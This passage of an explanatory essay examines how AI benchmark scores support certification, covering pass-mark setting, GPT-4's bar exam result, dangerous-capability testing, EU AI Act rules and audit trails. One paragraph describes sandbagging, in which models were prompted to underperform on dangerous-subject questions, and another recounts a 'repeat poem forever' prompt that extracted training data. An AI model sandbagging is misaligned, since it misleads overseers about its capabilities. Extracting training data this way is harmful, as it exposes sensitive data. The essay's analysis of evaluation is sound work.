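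That prediction would test whether the score depends on the choice of tasks or on prior exposure to them, but not whether the ability carries over to other work. A developer could invite outsiders to write new tasks every month and publish every result without ever asking whether a maintainer would accept the patches. New results could then correct claims about the model's ability to fix bugs of that kind, but the benchmark would still be self-validating as evidence that the model can do a programmer's job.

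## Certification: what a pass mark can support

A model's score of 80% on 500 coding tasks is a measurement. A company that prefers this model to one that scored 70% is comparing models. If the company lets any model that scores at least 75% change the company's code without review, it is certifying models, and 75% is its pass mark.

A benchmark can be useless for comparison and still work for certification. If the best models all score about 97%, the benchmark no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. A certificate doesn't need to distinguish between the people who hold it. Most learner drivers eventually pass their test, but the test keeps some dangerous ones off the road until they do.

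Certification needs a reason for setting the pass mark at 75% instead of 60% or 95%. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that even a perfect measurement can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold doesn't suit the context or the consequences of a mistake.

### How examiners choose a pass mark

Many licensing bodies set pass marks using a method named after William Angoff, a testing specialist who described it in 1971. A panel from the profession imagines a candidate who is barely good enough to practise. For each question, every panellist estimates the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. The organisers average the estimates for each question, then add up the averages to get the pass mark.

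Suppose two pharmacists judge a three-question exam:

| Question | First judge | Second judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum daily dose of a common painkiller | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Two drugs that patients shouldn't combine | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| A rare side effect | 40% | 20% | 30% |

The borderline candidate would get 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8 questions right on average, so the pass mark is 60%, which in practice means two correct answers out of three. On a 200-question exam with the same average, the pass mark would be 120. Panels often discuss their estimates and revise them after seeing how real candidates did. The pass mark still depends on judgement, but it is tied to a description of somebody fit to do the job.

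The method is less reliable when a model takes the exam. A pharmacist who knows the rare side effect almost certainly knows the maximum dose, so a person who gets two of the three questions right has usually got the easier two. A model might get the harder two right and the dose wrong. It would then pass with a gap that could kill someone. The panel would never have considered such a candidate, because hardly any pharmacist has that pattern of knowledge. The panel can't picture a borderline model instead, because nobody yet knows what one looks like.

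### What else stands behind a human licence

An exam result is only part of the reason to trust a newly qualified professional. Examiners also rely on candidates not having seen the questions and having the abilities that almost everyone has. After the exam, supervision and legal liability provide further protection.

The assumption that a model has not seen the test questions has clearly failed for some models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 check by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor using Codeforces problems. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to the site before September 5, 2021, but none added later. Examiners can fix this by writing new questions.

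New questions don't test the abilities that examiners take for granted. A person who passes a law exam can usually remember what a client said yesterday, notice when a case is too difficult and call a colleague. Examiners don't need to test people for these abilities, but somebody has to test a model for each one.

Supervision is easier to reproduce. New doctors spend years working under experienced ones, and a company can likewise have its staff check everything a model does for the first few months. Liability is harder to reproduce. A negligent lawyer can lose money and the right to practise, which is a reason to be careful. A model has no money or career to lose, so a court has to hold the developer or the company using it responsible, which gives them the incentive to take care.

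A model's mistakes also reach more people. A pharmacist who passes an exam but is wrong about a dose puts the customers of one shop at risk, while a model with the same gap may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks about that dose. Developers can also replace the model next month, and the certificate doesn't cover the replacement. *EvalSafetyGap* therefore recommends tying results to an exact version, and leaves certification to standardised, independent evaluation.

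### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. Many American states use this exam, the Uniform Bar Exam, to license lawyers. It has 400 points, half for multiple-choice questions and half for written work. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gave the model's total as 297, above the 273 that Arizona required.

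Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, examined the source of GPT-4's "top 10%" result. The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles. The figure roughly matched an unofficial conversion from the February exam in Illinois, but most February candidates have already failed in July. Compared with July candidates, GPT-4 was at about the 68th percentile. Martínez put it at about the 62nd among first-time candidates and the 48th among those who passed. On the written half, only about 15% of those who passed did worse than GPT-4. The researchers who had tested GPT-4 rejected his re-estimate, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

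The argument was about GPT-4's percentile, which, unlike a pass mark, depends on who else took the exam. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score of 158 but doubted how the researchers had graded the written work, which earned 140. With 158 points already, GPT-4 needed only 115 out of 200 on the written half to reach Arizona's pass mark. It would have failed only if the graders had been more than 25 points too generous, so the pass probably stands.

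Passing the exam doesn't establish that GPT-4 can do legal work. Martínez notes that the exam covers general law instead of the law of any one state, and that lawyers' daily work isn't answering multiple-choice questions. He also says that GPT-4 had in effect taken a closed-book exam with the book open, because it had absorbed so much legal text in training. A pass was therefore weaker evidence of competence for GPT-4 than for a law graduate.

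GPT-4 is now several generations old, and leading models comfortably pass written exams in law and medicine. A hospital or law firm therefore learns very little from one more pass. Evaluators have moved to tests that more closely resemble the work, such as Microsoft's simulated medical cases.

### Why "cannot" is harder to show than "can"

One well-checked success is enough to show that a model can do something, as with the unsolved mathematics problems. Showing that a model can't do something is much harder, and a developer needs to do this when it tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

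Suppose a developer tests for a dangerous ability with 100 tasks and will add safeguards if the model passes 50. Each attempt at a task has an independent 20% chance of success. With one attempt per task, the model passes about 20, far below the threshold. With five attempts, and credit for any success, it passes about 67. The five-attempt result is the relevant one for an attacker who can try five times and recognise a good answer.

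Elicitation is the work of getting a model to do its best. The European Union's code of practice for developers requires state-of-the-art elicitation, as Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains. Examples include better prompts, more computing time, tools and further training. Elicitation of this kind makes a low score more convincing, but evaluators can only try the methods they know about.

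The usual benchmark errors also have different consequences in a test for dangerous abilities. Leaked answers and lenient graders raise scores, which misleads a company that wants a model to write good code but makes a developer more cautious about a dangerous ability. Strict graders and poor prompts lower scores, so a buyer might miss a useful model, while a developer might release a harmful one. A low score on a danger test is better evidence of safety if the answers were in the model's training data than if they were not.

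A developer may want its model to look weak if a high score would bring extra regulation, whereas human candidates seldom try to fail an exam. Deliberately understating a model's ability is called sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 study by van der Weij and colleagues, who prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping their scores on harmless ones.

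Some pass marks are supposed to show that a model will behave safely every time, but people keep finding prompts nobody thought to test. Eriksson and colleagues recount another case, from 2023, in which researchers told ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever and it produced several megabytes of its training data, some of it sensitive. The rule of three doesn't cover such attacks, because it assumes that prompts are drawn at random from the tested pool, and an attacker looks for prompts outside it.

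### Pass marks in developers' safety frameworks

Developers nevertheless use test results to decide what to release. They explain how they do this in safety frameworks, which describe the abilities or risks that would lead them to add safeguards or hold back a model. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

The xAI framework, dated August 20, 2025, has an unusually plain pass mark. It uses MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it otherwise treats as true. One of xAI's conditions for deployment was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, which a model that lied in 49% of the test situations would have met.

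With a public number like this, outsiders can see whether the developer has kept to it. The test is also designed to provoke lies, so a model that lies in 49% of the test situations may lie much less often in ordinary use. But the score doesn't show how much less often, and a limit of one-half is hard to connect with any particular level of harm. A panel asked to picture a model only just honest enough to release would probably choose a lower limit. Developers can also train on public test situations, so a model might learn to be honest only in those.

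A safety margin would help when testing for dangerous abilities. A template framework from METR (2025) includes such margins, along with open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. If better tools have raised earlier models' scores by up to 15 points after release, a developer that considers a score of 50% dangerous should act at 35%. This is a reasonable precaution, though future tools may raise scores by more than 15 points.

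### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act makes benchmarks part of the law. Eriksson and colleagues list where it refers to them, including in the criteria for deciding which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Developers of those models have extra duties. Benchmarks are also supposed to help show that high-risk AI systems are accurate and robust, but the European Commission says the rules for those systems have been postponed until December 2027.

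The European Commission began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can now ask for access to a model to evaluate it, fine the model's developer up to 3% of global turnover, or have the model withdrawn. The Commission says it will first try to settle problems through technical discussions with developers.

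Developers can follow a voluntary code to help them comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) requires evaluations of systemic risk to be rigorous, and it defines rigour in three parts:

- **Internal validity:** the result is as accurate as possible within the test. Evaluators might show this with large enough samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, and precautions against training on test data.
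- **External validity:** the result is a suitable guide to behaviour outside the test. Evaluators might document how the test differs from real use.
- **Reproducibility:** other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

This covers much of the argument from score to claim. The scoring, sampling and prior-exposure premises mostly fall under internal validity, and transfer falls under external validity. The construct premise gets less attention, although the code does mention misleading correlations. Eriksson and colleagues show why those matter with the example of a program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but was really detecting the chest drains doctors had already inserted to treat them. Excluding X-rays that showed drains reduced its performance by more than 20%.

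The EU's Code of Practice doesn't set a common pass mark. Each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and uses them to decide whether to release a model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents it as an improvement that developers decide in advance which abilities would be unacceptable. This makes it harder to loosen the criteria after seeing a score, but a developer can still set lenient criteria at the start.

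Outside evaluators are a partial check on this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers must bring in independent evaluators unless they have shown that the model is about as safe as an existing safe model, or have made a reasonable effort and found none. The code counts evaluators as independent only if they don't depend on the developer for money or management. Even independent evaluators may lack suitable tests, because established benchmarks weren't designed to measure systemic risks, as Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) argue.

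The code also requires something like supervised practice, in which developers track serious incidents after release and report them to the authorities. They have two days if a model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These reports can reveal dangers that no test covered, but only after somebody has been harmed.

Eriksson and colleagues, who work for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but write in their own names, reviewed about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks. They concluded that quantitative benchmarks are currently "ill-suited" to provide the main assurance that policymakers want. They want a standard way to judge which benchmarks deserve trust. A later summary from the Centre, *AI benchmarking* (2025), lists conditions for relying on a benchmark, including clear documentation, well-defined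 tasks and attention to errors as well as successes.

### Checklists, claims and audit trails

Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations for benchmark makers from their review of 445 benchmarks. Makers should define the ability they are testing, keep other abilities from affecting the score, choose representative items, and explain any reuse of old data. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics, analyse the errors, and justify the test's validity. Bean and colleagues provide a short checklist for each recommendation, and they suggest publishing the checklist answers as an appendix, with a reason for every skipped item.

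The error analysis is the most useful of these for a pass mark. Two models may both fail 20% of a pharmacy exam, one missing questions about rare side effects and the other missing questions about maximum doses, and only the first might be fit to help in a pharmacy. Bean and colleagues found that GSM8K's makers did no such analysis. A checklist would have exposed that gap, but it can more easily record whether makers did something than how well they did it. Makers also can't foresee every decision that people will base on their benchmark's scores.

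Salaudeen and colleagues start from the decision a score is meant to inform. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* reduces their method to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. If the claim is about something measurable, such as accuracy on graduate-level science questions, an evaluator mainly has to check that the test covers the subject and that results hold in other settings. If the claim is about something other than what the test measures, the evaluator needs evidence that the score predicts it. A claim about reasoning needs more, including evidence that the score reflects reasoning and little else.

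This is close to Kane's approach and shares its practical advantages. Salaudeen and colleagues' opening example is less convincing. They suggest that success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. The Olympiad is for school pupils, and its problems aren't supposed to require university mathematics. People who do well at it usually learn linear algebra easily, but the same may not be true of language models. Giving the model some questions from the textbook would be safer, and quick.

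Their ratings of evidence, which they call subjective, run from "reasonable" to "insufficient", so two careful evaluators could disagree about the same claim. A regulator using the method for certification would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a rule for anyone who publishes scores: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's makers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would also include a separate score for that part. For example, if a model scored 80% on all 500 tasks but 72% on the 300 that survived an audit, readers should see both scores.

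Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the findings of its SWE-bench audits without labels for each task, so outsiders can't calculate the second score. He wants the same rule for developers' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding test but disclosed nothing about how it built or vetted the test.

The rule deserves wide adoption, and following it would take little extra work for a developer that has already done an audit. The risk is that developers can learn from a public list of hidden requirements exactly what a model needs to know to pass the broken tasks. Benchmark makers could avoid this by removing those tasks from the score before publishing the details. An audit trail also can't establish that a score transfers to other work. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees a score of 70% and reorganises a team around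 the model. With a full audit trail, the director would know how far to trust the 70% but still not know whether the model could do the team's work.

### Rewriting "80% on X"

Suppose a developer announces that its model scored 80% on a benchmark of 500 bug reports, and evaluators then check a random sample of the results by hand. Of 100 patches that passed the tests, 90 are correct. Of 50 that failed, 5 are correct. The estimated share of correct patches is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. The margin of error is about six points, allowing for the limited number of tasks and the small samples.

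The developer could replace its headline with this statement:

> In November 2026, version 2.1 of the model attempted 500 bug reports from 12 public Python projects, once each, with our published harness and no internet access. All the reports were newer than its training data. It passed the tests on 400 (80%). We estimate from hand checks that 74% of its patches were correct, with a 95% interval of 68% to 80% for similar bugs in these projects. Results elsewhere may differ by more. We recommend the model for drafting patches that a programmer will review, and have not tested it for unreviewed changes or private code.

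A buyer can work out a pass mark by comparing the time a correct patch saves with the time a wrong one wastes. Suppose that, with review, a correct patch saves a programmer 60 minutes and a wrong one wastes 20. The buyer then gains time on average if more than 20/(60 + 20) = 25% of the patches are correct. If the buyer skips the review, a correct patch saves 70 minutes, but a wrong one takes ten hours to repair. The pass mark is then 600/(70 + 600), or about 90%.

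If the company's bugs are like those in the test, the model easily passes the first mark and clearly misses the second. If a wrong patch took only one hour to repair, the second mark would fall to 46%, and the model would pass that too. These marks are based on averages, so they wouldn't be enough for a bank where one bad patch could cause thousands of wrong payments. The bank would also need to know how bad the model's worst patches are, and 500 tasks may not include one.
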